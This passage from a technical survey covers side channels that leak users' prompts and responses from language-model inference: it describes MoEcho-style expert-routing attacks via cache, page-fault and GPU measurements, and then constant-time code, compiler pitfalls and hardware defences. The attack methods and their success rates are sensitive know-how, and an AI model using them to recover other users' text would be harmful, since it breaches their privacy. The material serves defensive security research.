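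With 100 neurons, the reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of text overlap with a maximum of 1, for every model and dataset tested. The attack recovered both prompts and responses and slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%. Jo and colleagues assumed that the victim had protected its embedding table, so the attack shows that protecting the table lookups isn't enough if the software skips neurons.

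The attack relies on page faults, which an ordinary program can't observe in this way, and the attacker needs the base model's weights. Activations in Llama 2 and Gemma are rarely zero, so the researchers had to modify PowerInfer to zero out the smallest half.

Running part of the work on a GPU protected some models more than others. When the GPU handled the busiest half of the neurons and only the rest were visible from the host, three of the five models still leaked perfectly with 50 neurons monitored. For OPT-6.7B, the BLEU score fell to 0.03 even with 400 monitored.

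### How expert routing reveals a prompt

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router gives every expert a score for each token and sends the token to the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *u* is the token's vector, *I* is the set of chosen experts, *e*ᵢ(*u*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ is its weight, the layer computes

*h* = *u* + Σ *g*ᵢ*e*ᵢ(*u*), summed over *i* in *I*.

The software reads the weights of only the chosen experts, so this step fails the equal-length test even if the model's attention is dense.

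*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mainly attacks DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 26 mixture-of-experts layers with 64 experts each and uses six experts per token in each layer. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts one after another, so an attacker can learn how many tokens each expert received, but not which ones. During decoding, the attacker can learn which experts handled each token.

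The number of tokens routed to some experts differs between topics. The difference was statistically significant for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, and for 85 between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer.

Ding and colleagues developed two ways to observe the experts on a CPU and two on a GPU.

| Channel | Hardware | What it measures | Accuracy |
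|---|---|---|---|
| Cache occupancy | CPU | Tokens per expert | 0.901 correlation with true counts |
| Pageout+Reload | CPU | Experts used for each output token | 99.2% |
| Performance counter | GPU | Tokens per expert | 0.993 correlation with true counts |
| TLB Evict+Reload | GPU | Experts used for each output token | 94.3% |

The cache occupancy attack runs on the same core as the victim and times its own accesses to the L1 instruction cache and the L2 cache. These accesses slow down when the victim starts or finishes a matrix multiplication, because the victim then runs a wider range of instructions. The slowdowns mark when each expert starts and stops, and the time between them is longer for an expert with more tokens.

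Ordinary Flush+Reload doesn't work for the second CPU channel because a single expert is larger than the cache. By the end of a decoding step, the cache holds traces of only the last expert. The researchers instead asked the operating system to move the first page of every expert out of memory, waited for the victim to produce a token, and timed how long each page took to load. Pages from experts the victim had used were already back in memory, so they loaded quickly. Like Flush+Reload, this method requires the attacker and victim to share memory, but it measures what is in main memory rather than in a processor cache.

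On the GPU, Nvidia's profiling tool reports how many threads each operation uses, and this number is proportional to the number of tokens an expert receives. The TLB attack is less precise because one TLB entry covers 32 MB and neighbouring experts share entries. In one example, the victim used experts 60, 62 and 63, and the attacker wrongly identified 61 as well.

### What MoEcho recovered

The illness test used artificial health records, and the attacker had to identify which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. For short prompts that followed a known template, the attacker succeeded 99.8% of the time on both the CPU and the GPU, compared with 0.86% for random guessing.

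The attack succeeded less often on free-form prompts. Even when the attacker knew the exact token counts, the success rate for DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones. For Qwen1.5-MoE, which has 60 experts per layer, the rates were 74.4% and 94.5%. For TinyMixtral, which has only four experts per layer, they were below 10%. The 99.8% figure is therefore a good estimate for forms and medical templates, but not for ordinary conversation.

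The attack recovered 92.8% of response tokens on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Perfect knowledge of the chosen experts gave 93.6%, so measurement errors lowered the CPU result by only 0.8 percentage points. The mistakes tended to be in specific details. One reconstruction turned "house mouse (Mus musculus)" into "home mouse (Gall arei)", and another changed 1999 to 1989.

These results also depend on suitable training data. When the researchers trained the attack on medical answers and used it on general text, the success rate with perfect routing information was 67.8%. Training on all three datasets raised it to 92.6%, but collecting that data took 193 hours. Other users running the same model interfered with the measurements. With three competing workloads, accuracy in identifying experts fell from 99.2% to 81.4% for Pageout+Reload and from 94.3% to 68.3% for the TLB attack.

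Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) show in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that a better decoder can extract more from the same kind of information. They studied gpt-oss-20b, which chooses four of 32 experts for each token in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible choices per layer, so one layer can reveal at most about 15.1 bits (log₂ 35,960), and all 24 layers at most 363 bits. The choices are uneven, which lowers the limit to about 206 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits.

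A simple network that identified each token separately got 63.1% of tokens right. A transformer that used all the routing choices for a 32-token passage got 91.2% right on ordinary web text. But Nuriyev and Kulp took these choices directly from the model rather than through a side channel. They also assumed that the attacker knows which experts were chosen for every token in every layer, whereas the prefill attack in MoEcho reveals only totals. Their result applies most directly to decoding, or to a malicious machine that runs part of a model and has direct access to the routing.

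A newer attack, *PolicySniff* (2026), also exploits the way software runs experts one after another on a shared GPU, but doesn't need performance counters. It infers which of two authorization settings is in force and does not recover text.

Ding and colleagues suggest several defences against MoEcho. Developers could add noise to the router during training, make the experts less specialized, run them in random order, or spread them across several devices. Operators could balance the work between experts, isolate shared hardware, watch for suspicious programs, or restrict access to precise timers, performance counters and the system call that moves pages out of memory. The researchers did not measure the effectiveness or overhead of any of these defences. Restricting the system call and the counters looks like the easiest step, but it would block only particular measurements, and the routing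 would still depend on the text.

### The cost of computing everything

The most direct remedy is to do all the work the model would otherwise skip, then discard the results it doesn't need. Sparse attention would become dense attention. In Chen and colleagues' prefill example, which selected 10% of the prompt's tokens, this would mean reading ten times as many keys and values. Jo and colleagues say that processing every neuron would give up a speedup of up to two times. A model with early exit would have to run all its layers for every token.

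In a mixture-of-experts model, the software would run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted outputs by zero. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 16.4 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token, so this would take roughly 5.9 times as much arithmetic (16.4/2.8). For TinyMixtral, which has 701 million parameters and uses 400 million per token, the ratio is about 1.8.

The effect on speed depends on how many tokens the server processes together. When it generates one token for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory. At two bytes per parameter, the server would read 32.8 GB per token instead of 5.6 GB. With memory that delivers 1,000 GB per second, the minimum time per token would rise from 5.6 to 32.8 milliseconds.

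A busy server already reads most of the experts. If 32 tokens each choose six of the 64 experts independently and evenly, the expected share in use is 1 − (58/64)³², or about 96%. Running every expert on every token would then add little memory traffic, but each expert would process all 32 tokens instead of an average of three. A server limited by arithmetic would still slow down by a factor of almost six.

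An approach with less overhead during prefill is to add dummy tokens that hide only the number of tokens each expert receives. *CipherGenome* (2026) tested this in an encrypted model for analysing DNA. From the token counts alone, a classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from 54.9% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. Padding every expert in a layer to match the busiest one reduced this to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many token slots. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times the resources needed without padding.

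*CryptoMoE* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also balances the load between experts to hide the routing when a model runs on encrypted data. Encrypted computation has very different overheads from ordinary inference, so neither result is a reliable estimate of the slowdown on a normal server. Padding helps much less during decoding. When a server generates one token using six of 64 experts, hiding the choice means giving the other 58 a dummy token, which is the same as running every expert.

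*SecMoE* (2026), another system for encrypted inference, fetches the chosen expert's weights without revealing which one it is, then runs only that expert. The simplest way to do this on an ordinary CPU would be to read every expert's weights and keep the ones needed. This would avoid most of the extra arithmetic, but the processor would still have to read all 32.8 GB for each token.

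## What constant-time code guarantees and costs

Running every expert and discarding most of the results is an extreme case of constant-time programming, which cryptographers have long used to protect ciphers. The same techniques work on an embedding table or a token sampler, but the extra work grows with the amount of data the secret could point to.

### The formal definition

Definitions of constant-time code start from a leakage trace, a log of what an attacker might observe while the program runs. In *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025), the trace contains the address of every read and write and the outcome of every conditional jump, but not the values in memory. If *T*(*x*, *s*) is the trace for public input *x* and secret *s*, a deterministic program is constant-time if

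*T*(*x*, *s*) = *T*(*x*, *s*′) for every *x* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′.

The definition does not specify what counts as public. *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* (2025) gives the example of an array with a public length and secret contents. For a tokenizer, *x* would be the length of the prompt in bytes and *s* would be its text. A deterministic tokenizer that met this definition would also pass the equal-length test, which is looser because it allows randomized reads.

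Some instructions take longer for certain numbers, so a stricter definition adds their operands to the trace. *DALC-CT* (2026), a paper on a constant-time checking tool, refers to path-based, address-based and operand-based policies. Not every checker covers all three. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) lists integer division as a possible source of leaks but leaves it out of its model, so a program can pass that check and still leak through division.

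### Why running time can still vary

Whether a memory access hits or misses in the cache depends on its address, not on the value stored there. Two runs with the same trace therefore produce the same hits and misses if the cache starts in the same state and other programs behave the same way. In practice, other programs interfere and running times vary, but the variation reveals nothing about the secret.

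Running time also depends on public data. A constant-time model takes longer to process 2,000 tokens than 20, which is a problem if the length is sensitive. *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that trains decision trees on private records. The attacker wants to know whether the data includes one particular record, so even the number of records is secret. In a demonstration with datasets of about three records, running time alone was enough to detect the difference 29% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The researchers' constant-time version still has to loop over every record, so they could only put a limit on the leak.

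A program can have equal running times without being constant-time. In *Eliminating Timing Side-Channel Leaks using Program Repair*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2018) aimed to equalize total running time, which protects against an attacker who can only time the whole program. One of their methods loads a table into the cache beforehand so that every lookup hits. They point out that a Flush+Reload attacker could evict the table after it loads and then see which line the program brings back.

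### Replacing a branch with a mask

Suppose a program sets *r* to *a* if a secret condition *c* is true and to *b* otherwise. The constant-time version computes a mask *m*, a number whose bits are all ones or all zeros, and uses it to combine the two values:

```
m = 0 - c                      # c is 1 or 0, so m is all ones or all zeros
r = (a AND m) OR (b AND NOT m)
```

With four-bit values *a* = 0110 and *b* = 1010, a mask of 1111 selects *a*, giving 0110, and a mask of 0000 selects *b*, giving 1010. The processor executes the same instructions in both cases.

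A simpler idea is to keep the branch and give both sides the same number and type of instructions. When Wu and colleagues tried this on a cipher, their simulated processor still took 88,014 cycles with one key and 87,624 with another, because of hidden effects such as instruction caching. When they removed the branches, it took 90,844 cycles with either key.

### Scanning a small embedding table

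To hide which entry of a table *T* a program needs, the program can read all *n* entries and use a mask to keep only entry *s*:

```
r = 0
for i = 0 to n - 1:
    m = all ones if i == s, otherwise all zeros
    r = r OR (T[i] AND m)
```

The comparison that sets *m* must compile to code without a branch. For example, suppose an embedding table has four rows, numbered from 0: (3, 1), (4, 1), (5, 9) and (2, 6). For token 2, the program reads all four rows, masks out rows 0, 1 and 3, and returns (5, 9). For token 0, it makes the same reads in the same order and returns (3, 1).

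If an attacker can tell only which cache lines a program accesses, the program can sometimes read just one entry per line. Wu and colleagues show that this reduces the scan of a 256-byte cipher table from 256 reads to four. The position read within each line still depends on the secret, so the shortcut fails against an attacker who can distinguish accesses within a line. The shortcut also doesn't reduce memory traffic for a large embedding table, because each row fills many cache lines and the program still has to touch every line.

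Scanning the 1.05 GB embedding table from the earlier example would take at least 21 milliseconds per output token at a memory bandwidth of 50 GB per second. During prefill, the program could read each row once and compare it with every token in the prompt, which would keep main-memory traffic at 1.05 GB. It would still have to apply a separate mask for each token, so 200 tokens would take 200 times as much masking work as one. ORAM avoids scanning the whole table by moving entries around as the program uses them.

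### Choosing the most likely token

At the end of each decoding step, the simplest way to choose a token is to find the highest of the model's *V* scores. An ordinary program might do it like this:

```
best = 0
for i = 1 to V - 1:
    if z[i] > z[best]: best = i
```

This code leaks in two ways. The branch reveals when the program finds a new highest score, and the address of `z[best]` reveals which token is currently in the lead. The constant-time version keeps the highest score in a separate variable and updates both variables with masks:

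```
best = 0
top = z[0]
for i = 1 to V - 1:
    m = all ones if z[i] > top, otherwise all zeros
    top  = (z[i] AND m) OR (top AND NOT m)
    best = (i AND m) OR (best AND NOT m)
```

For scores of 1.2, 3.4, 0.5 and 2.0, the mask is all ones only at *i* = 1, so the program chooses token 1. Different scores change the masks but not which memory locations the program reads. The constant-time version does little extra work because the ordinary version also has to go through the whole vocabulary.

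Many applications instead choose the token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A simple sampler adds up the probabilities and stops when the total passes a random number, so the number of steps reveals the token. A constant-time sampler has to continue to the end of the list. However the token is chosen, it is still secret, and the program will leak it at the next step if it uses it as the index in an ordinary embedding or detokenizer lookup.

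### Arithmetic that takes longer for some numbers

Dense attention reads the same addresses for any text of a given length, but it also computes exponentials, and a software library may branch to different code depending on the size of the exponential's input. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, found that the time microcontrollers took to compute exponentials and divisions depended on the input, and that the timing patterns revealed which activation function a network used.

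Even a single multiplication can take a variable amount of time. In the standard 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision, called a normal number, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The format can also represent smaller numbers, called subnormals, with less precision, and some processors handle them slowly. *BlackJack* (2023) gives the example of an x86 system on which multiplying two normal numbers took 10 cycles if the result was normal and 124 if it was subnormal.

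Softmax can produce subnormal numbers. If a token's score is 90 below the highest score, its attention weight before normalization is *e*⁻⁹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, which is subnormal. Multiplying a 128-number value vector by that weight could trigger 128 slow operations. Gaps this large are probably uncommon, and no published attack seems to have used them to recover text. *BlackJack* describes an attack on the weights of a private network. The attacker varies an input until the multiplication slows down, then calculates the network's weight from that input.

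Many processors have a setting that replaces subnormals with zero, which removes the delay but loses a tiny amount of accuracy. Other defences change how the program represents numbers. Kirschte and colleagues adapted a library that does fixed-point arithmetic in constant time, while *Leaky Nets* (2021) proposed a modified floating-point representation for small embedded processors. Doing every multiplication in a large transformer this way would probably be far too slow.

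### Activation functions on a microcontroller

In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) wrote constant-time versions of five activation functions for an ARM Cortex-M4 running at 84 MHz. They first tested a less demanding defence, adding random delays. An attacker who had measured each function in advance could still identify the one in use after about 2,000 timings, because the delays didn't hide the differences in average running time.

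Their constant-time code replaces the exponentials in tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, with a ratio of two polynomials:

tanh(*x*) ≈ *x* · *P*(*x*²)/*Q*(*x*²).

The formula uses a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications and one division. It becomes inaccurate for large inputs, so the program returns 1 or −1 when |*x*| is more than about 4.97. It uses a mask to choose between the formula's result and the constant. Sigmoid, Swish and GELU can all be written in terms of tanh, so they reuse the same code. Sigmoid, for example, is ½(1 + tanh(*x*/2)).

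In the main test, the researchers ran each function five times on every whole number from −500 to 500. All the protected versions took exactly 108 cycles every time.

| Function | Average cycles before | Cycles after | Largest error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 | None |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 | 0.00005 |
| Tanh | 157 | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 | 0.0011 |

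Three of the functions became faster, but only because the polynomials replaced a slower library routine. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, became 12 times slower because the researchers added dummy arithmetic to hide which function the network used. The dummy arithmetic is unnecessary when the model is public, and the original ReLU already took the same nine cycles for every input.

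The errors are small, but testing only whole numbers missed the largest error for Swish. The program returns *x* itself for inputs above 8. Just above 8, the true value is about 7.9973, so the error is about 0.0027.

GELU and Swish are the most relevant of the five to language models, since many transformers use one of them in the feed-forward step. The formulas and masks could be reused on a server, but the cycle counts could not, because the Cortex-M4 has no conventional cache hierarchy. Tyvodar and colleagues tested individual functions, not a whole network, and warn that exact timing may depend on the processor, compiler and optimization settings. The division would also need checking, because some floating-point instructions on x86 processors take a variable amount of time. Speed is less of a concern, because a neuron with 4,096 inputs needs 4,096 multiplications each time its activation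 function runs, so a slower function would add little to the total.

### Converting ordinary programs automatically

Rewriting a large program by hand is slow and error-prone. Borrello, D'Elia and colleagues (2021), in *Constantine*, built a tool that does it during compilation. The tool runs the program on test inputs and tracks where the secret goes, to find the branches and memory accesses that depend on it. It then changes the program in three ways:

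- Both sides of a secret branch run, and a variable called *taken* prevents the wrong side from changing the program's data.
- A secret memory access touches every location that it could possibly refer to.
- A loop whose length depends on the secret runs for the largest number of rounds seen so far, with dummy rounds at the end if necessary.

The tool also replaces variable-time division with a software routine. The tool's protection depends on the test inputs, because it can miss a secret-dependent branch that those inputs never reach. If a loop runs longer than in any earlier run, it leaks briefly until the tool adjusts the limit.

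Protection at the level of cache lines added an average overhead of 11% for 23 cipher modules and 33% for six small algorithms. Protecting individual four-byte words raised these figures to 16% and 68%. One of the small algorithms, matrix multiplication, had no measurable slowdown because it already contained no secret-dependent branches or addresses. This is encouraging for transformers, which spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

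The tool did much worse on a larger routine, for digital signatures in the wolfSSL library. The protected version took 12.7 times as long as the original, and its program file was 16 times larger. Each operation took 8 milliseconds, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for wolfSSL's own handwritten constant-time version.

### Faster scans with AVX-512

AVX-512 is a set of Intel instructions that process 64 bytes, the size of a cache line, at once. A mask selects which of the 16 four-byte numbers in the line to read or write. Constantine used these instructions to speed up its scans, but Intel had not documented whether their timing could reveal the mask. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *VeCT*, tested this on two Intel processors, running each instruction 100,000 times in every configuration. They derived three rules:

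- Reading from consecutive addresses is safe with any mask.
- Writing to consecutive addresses is safe if the mask selects at least one number.
- Reading or writing scattered addresses is safe only if the mask selects all the numbers and the program touches the same cache lines every time.

Constantine broke the third rule. When a secret condition was false, the program was not supposed to write, so the mask was all zeros and the processor skipped most of the work. A write took about 10.3 times as long when the condition was true, and the cache state also revealed roughly where the program had written.

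Jiang and Zhang fixed this flaw and then built a faster tool, VeCT. It reserves a dummy slot in every cache line, so the program can always write something without first reading the old contents. VeCT can also combine several lookups in the same table into a single scan.

VeCT was compared with the repaired version of Constantine on 29 programs. The table shows overheads for four of those programs, using instructions for consecutive addresses. The values in the last column were calculated by applying VeCT's reported percentage reduction to the column before it.

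| Program | Original Constantine, as reported in 2021 | Repaired Constantine | VeCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camellia cipher (Libgcrypt) | 1% | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| DES cipher (Chronos) | 14% | 10.7× | 8.0× |
| Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm | 51% | 25.3× | 16.7× |
| Twofish cipher (Libgcrypt) | 92% | 64.4× | 23.1× |

The repair alone is unlikely to explain the huge gap between the first two columns. Borrello and colleagues timed whole programs, while Jiang and Zhang timed only specific functions, such as encryption, where the extra work is concentrated. The two studies also used different processors. Jiang and Zhang's figures are a better guide to how much the protected step itself slows down, while Borrello and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the effect on a program that spends most of its time on other things.

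The repaired Constantine had an average overhead of 16.6× across all 29 programs, which VeCT reduced by 42.9%. VeCT reduced the overhead by 98.9% for one version of AES, which makes many independent lookups in the same tables.

Neither study tested a neural network. Most of the programs were ciphers with tables of a few kilobytes at most, so the averages can't be used to predict a language model's slowdown.

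### Hardware support for large tables

Miao, Kandemir and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Support for Constant-Time Programming*, measured how the slowdown from scanning grows with the size of the table. Their test program counted how many values fell into each bin. The protected version took about twice as many cycles as the original with 1,000 bins, and up to 50 times as many with 10,000. Accesses to the L1 data cache rose from 142,154 to 18.9 million, while reads from main memory hardly changed. The slowdown therefore came from repeatedly reading data already in the cache, and from the extra instructions this required.

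One proposal adds a small table to the processor that records which lines of each memory page are in the cache, along with two new instructions that let a program use this information. Suppose a secret lookup could refer to any of five lines, and three of them are already cached. The program reads the line it needs and loads the two missing lines, making three accesses instead of five. All five lines are then in the cache regardless of which one the program needed, so an attacker learns nothing from their presence. The processor must also avoid recording which line the program used most recently, because that record could affect which line the processor evicts next.

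In a simulator, Miao and colleagues' design reduced the overhead of constant-time code by a factor of about seven on three programs with large tables. It gave little benefit for most ciphers, because their tables are already small enough to scan quickly. It would not help much with a 1.05 GB embedding table either, because the simulated processor's largest cache held 16 MB and almost every line would still have to come from main memory. The tokenizer's hash table is a better fit, at about 8.9 MB for Llama 3.2, but it is still larger than the L1 and L2 caches for which they tested the design.

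## Why the guarantee is hard to extend to a whole inference system

The constant-time code described so far protects single functions, such as a table scan or an activation function. A transformer spends most of its time repeating the same few matrix operations, so size is a fairly modest obstacle to protecting a whole inference system, despite the common objection that such systems are too large and irregular. The software around those operations, the compiler and the processor cause more trouble.

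### Checking a large but regular program

A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per output token, but nearly all of them come from a few loops that every layer reuses. A tool that analyses the code needs to examine each loop only once, however many times the loop runs.

Tools that observe a running program benefit from this regularity too. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of constant-time programming, describes one called TIMECOP. It marks secret data as uninitialized, then runs the compiled program under Valgrind, a debugging tool that reports any branch or memory address that depends on uninitialized data.

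Like Constantine, TIMECOP can normally miss leaks in code that its test inputs never reach. But if it reports nothing for a 20-token prompt, public data alone determined every branch and address in that run, so any other 20-token prompt would follow the same path. One run per prompt length is therefore enough, if the tracking is reliable. Dense attention should pass, but TIMECOP would flag an ordinary tokenizer at its first lookup, as well as a conditional step like the one in FlashAttention-4. TIMECOP relies on Valgrind, which only follows code on the CPU, so it can't check the GPU programs that do most of the computation on a typical server.

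Another tool, dudect, times a function on two classes of input and tests whether the timings differ statistically. It needs no source code, but it can't locate a leak, and subtle leaks may take millions of measurements to detect. At 10 milliseconds per token, a million measurements would take less than three hours, so the test is practical even for a language model. But dudect would miss any leak that doesn't change the total running time.

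Work on processors suggests how a proof could scale. In *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware*, Deutschmann, Müller and colleagues (2023) checked whether the data in a processor can affect its timing. Their method compares two copies of the design that start in the same control state but hold different data. At first they followed both copies for several clock cycles, and some proofs for BOOM, a complex processor, took over 20 hours. They then proved in five seconds that the control signals stay equal for one cycle from any permitted starting state, so by induction they stay equal forever.

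A transformer's layers usually repeat the same code, so a similar proof could cover one layer and extend to the whole stack. No published proof of this kind appears to exist for a complete language model.

### Leaks between constant-time parts

Combining two constant-time components gives a constant-time system only if everything the first passes to the second as public really is public. The number of tokens is a problem because the model's layers treat it as public, but the tokenizer computes it from the secret text.

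Cryptographers have run into this problem repeatedly. Brumley describes how developers protect a cipher's arithmetic but overlook the code that feeds it. The closest parallel to a tokenizer is base64, a format for storing keys as text. Decoders usually convert each character to a number by looking it up in a table. In five widely used libraries, an attacker who watched the program load an RSA key once could recover part of the key, even if the later arithmetic was constant-time. BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, had already replaced the table with arithmetic in 2017.

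Memory management can also leak information. Brumley cites a flaw in a division routine that revealed the top bit of a secret because the program resized a data structure to fit the number. Tokenizers build strings and lists whose sizes depend on the text, so an ordinary memory allocator could leak similarly.

Even a library with a constant-time routine may not use it. In one case, the code that loaded keys in an obscure format failed to select OpenSSL's constant-time routines, and a single recording of the L1 cache was enough to recover the private key.

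Inference software also chooses routines while it runs. Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks a GPU program, or kernel, partly by the sizes of the matrices. In a dense model, those sizes depend only on public lengths, so the choice reveals nothing new. In a mixture-of-experts model, one dimension of an expert's input matrix is the number of tokens sent to that expert, so the choice of kernel can depend on the text. This is hard for anyone outside Nvidia to rule out because the library's source code isn't published.

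The scheduler, which decides which requests to process next, may be easier to handle because it can work from arrival times and lengths alone. Prefix caching removes this separation between scheduling and text, because whether a request matches a cached prefix depends on its text.

### What happened in OpenSSL and BoringSSL

Brumley also tested whether careful cryptographic libraries leak at a boundary of this kind. Under the standard for elliptic-curve keys, a private key for the P-384 curve should take up 48 bytes, with leading zeros if necessary. OpenSSL and BoringSSL also accept files that omit these zeros. They then have less data to process for a short key, so the loading time can reveal the key's length.

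The experiment used keys of 33 different lengths and loaded each key 1,000 times on an Intel desktop processor. The patched version in the table is Brumley's own modification of BoringSSL.

| Library | Information about key length per timing | Timings needed to judge a key more likely short than not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 0.0031 bits | About 1,000 |
| BoringSSL | 0.6104 bits | About 10 |
| BoringSSL, patched | 0.0055 bits | About 100,000 |

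BoringSSL leaked about 200 times as much information as OpenSSL, even though BoringSSL aims to resist attackers on the same machine and OpenSSL's security policy does not cover such attacks. This is possibly because BoringSSL's constant-time base64 decoder does more work per character, so a missing byte saves more time, but Brumley did not isolate the cause.

The patch loads a full-length dummy key in a second thread and waits for both threads to finish. This makes the attack far slower but does not make the code constant-time. BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but declined to change the code, saying their constant-time guarantee covers only fixed-width inputs.

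The leak does little practical harm. Only about one key in 256 is short, and an attacker who can exploit short keys could guess that a given key is short. Brumley knows of no attack that uses the leak. The same problem is more serious in a tokenizer, because the number of tokens routinely varies with the text.

### How a compiler can undo a table scan

Constant-time source code can also lose that property when a compiler translates it into machine instructions. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* illustrates this with a masked table scan like the one used earlier for an embedding table. LLVM is the toolkit behind several compilers, including Clang, a widely used C compiler.

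Since a mask of zeros makes the result zero whatever the table entry contains, the compiler can skip the read. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support*, the company's proposal to LLVM's developers, shows the instructions that Clang 20.1.0 produced for an x86-64 processor with light optimization. In simplified form, they do this:

```
r = 0
for i = 0 to n - 1:
    if i == s: v = T[i]
    else:      v = 0
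    r = r OR v
```

The program still gives the correct answer, so ordinary tests pass, but it now branches on the secret *s* and reads only entry *s*. An embedding lookup compiled this way would again be vulnerable to Flush+Reload.

LLVM can make this change in several steps. One part recognizes the masking pattern and replaces it with a general "select" operation. Another turns the select into a conditional move, an x86 instruction that takes the same time whichever value it selects. A later step may then replace the conditional move with a branch to make the program faster.

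Researchers at ETH Zürich ran 44,604 experiments on production cryptographic libraries and found leaks introduced by compilers, according to Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025). The researchers' paper, *Breaking Bad* (2024), found that compilers often add branches to skip slow operations. Slight changes to the source code could trigger the problem, so the paper concludes that it is very hard to avoid without checking the compiled program.

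Even a check of the compiled program can miss violations. Brumley notes that popular decompilers, which turn machine code back into readable code, can optimize them away.

### A compiler instruction for constant-time selection

Programmers currently work around the compiler by writing the sensitive steps in assembly language, disguising the masks, or turning off optimization. Turning off optimization for a whole inference program would probably make the program far too slow.

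Trail of Bits proposed a function, `__builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)`, that returns *a* if the condition is true and *b* otherwise. LLVM labels the operation during compilation so that the usual optimizations don't turn it into a branch. It becomes a conditional move on x86-64 and an equivalent instruction on 64-bit Arm. Processors without such an instruction use a sequence of masking operations. In a table scan, the program would read `T[i]` at every step and pass the value to this function. Trail of Bits reports that in early tests at ETH Zürich, the function preserved the constant-time property at every optimization level and added little overhead for most cryptographic operations.

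The function protects only the selection itself, so a programmer can still use the result as an address or in a slow division. In the discussion of the proposal, the LLVM developer Eli Friedman argued that the compiler needs a separate type for secret values so that it can also control what other instructions do with them. Others replied that this would take much more work and that a partial solution would still help, since most cryptographic code is written in C. Trail of Bits aims to preserve code that is already constant-time and leaves programmers to write that code correctly.

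The function was slow to reach users. In May 2026, LLVM's page for *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026) showed that the function's test was still failing, and LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1.0 do not list it among the new built-in functions.

GPUs add a further compilation step. For Nvidia hardware, LLVM produces an intermediate language called PTX, which Nvidia's closed-source compiler translates into machine instructions, sometimes on the user's machine. A guarantee from LLVM would not cover that translation.

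### Instruction timing and processor modes

Even the right machine instructions can leak data through their timing, and not only when they handle subnormal numbers. Some older 32-bit Arm chips took two to five cycles to multiply, depending on how many leading zero bytes one of the numbers had. Division causes similar problems. Many implementations of Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, divide a secret by a fixed number. Their programmers expected the compiler to replace the division with a multiplication or shifts, but with some settings it produced a division instruction whose timing varied with the secret.

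Processor designers have responded by promising fixed timing for certain instructions. Arm has a mode for this called data-independent timing (DIT), and Intel has a similar one, which Trail of Bits calls DOIT. RISC-V, an open processor standard, has an extension called Zkt that lists instructions whose timing must not depend on their data.

Trail of Bits' function does not turn these modes on, so its guarantee can depend on whether the program runs with DIT enabled, as Tatham (2025) pointed out in a review of *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic*. Changing the setting can be slow, so a cryptographic program may switch it on once for a group of operations. An inference server handles secret text almost continuously, so it would have to leave the mode on, and there appear to be no published measurements of how much this would slow down a language model.

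The modes also help only with the instructions they cover. RISC-V's list comes from an extension for cryptography, whereas inference relies heavily on floating-point arithmetic. All three are CPU features, and Nvidia does not appear to publish a comparable guarantee for its GPUs.

### Prefetchers that read the data

An ordinary prefetcher predicts the next address from the addresses a program has already used. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also examines the values in memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher may load the data stored there. A secret can then leave a trace in the cache even if the program only adds or multiplies it. Deutschmann and colleagues cite Augury, an attack that demonstrated this risk on Apple processors.

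Token numbers could conceivably trigger such a prefetcher. Software often stores them as four-byte integers, so two neighbouring tokens fill the eight bytes of an address. Tokens 976 and 4853, the first two in the earlier GPT-5 example, would form hexadecimal 12F5000003D0, which has the format of a valid address on many systems. The prefetcher could load something useful to an attacker only if the program had memory at that address, which would usually be a coincidence. No published attack seems to have recovered a prompt this way.

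Turning on a timing mode such as data-independent timing (DIT) doesn't necessarily stop the prefetcher. A contributor to the discussion of Trail of Bits' proposal said that the prefetcher on Apple's M1 and M2 chips was controlled separately from DIT. The prefetcher can also read secret data when the program is using public data nearby. The contributor suggested storing secrets in separate memory that the program can access only while the operating system has the necessary protections on.

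Hiding only which cache lines a program reads has also failed in practice. Code that Intel added to OpenSSL in 2005 protected only that information, and an attack called CacheBleed later recovered an RSA key from it by exploiting conflicts between smaller units of the cache.

### Proving that a processor keeps its promises

Deutschmann and colleagues used their method to identify instructions on several open-source RISC-V processors whose timing depends on data. On BOOM, they proved that integer arithmetic other than division is safe, including multiplication. The timing of integer division, branches, floating-point division and square roots depends on data. Other floating-point arithmetic takes the same time for any numbers but can set an error flag, so a program must avoid reading that flag. These results are encouraging for matrix multiplication, but the researchers did not examine BOOM's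 memory instructions.

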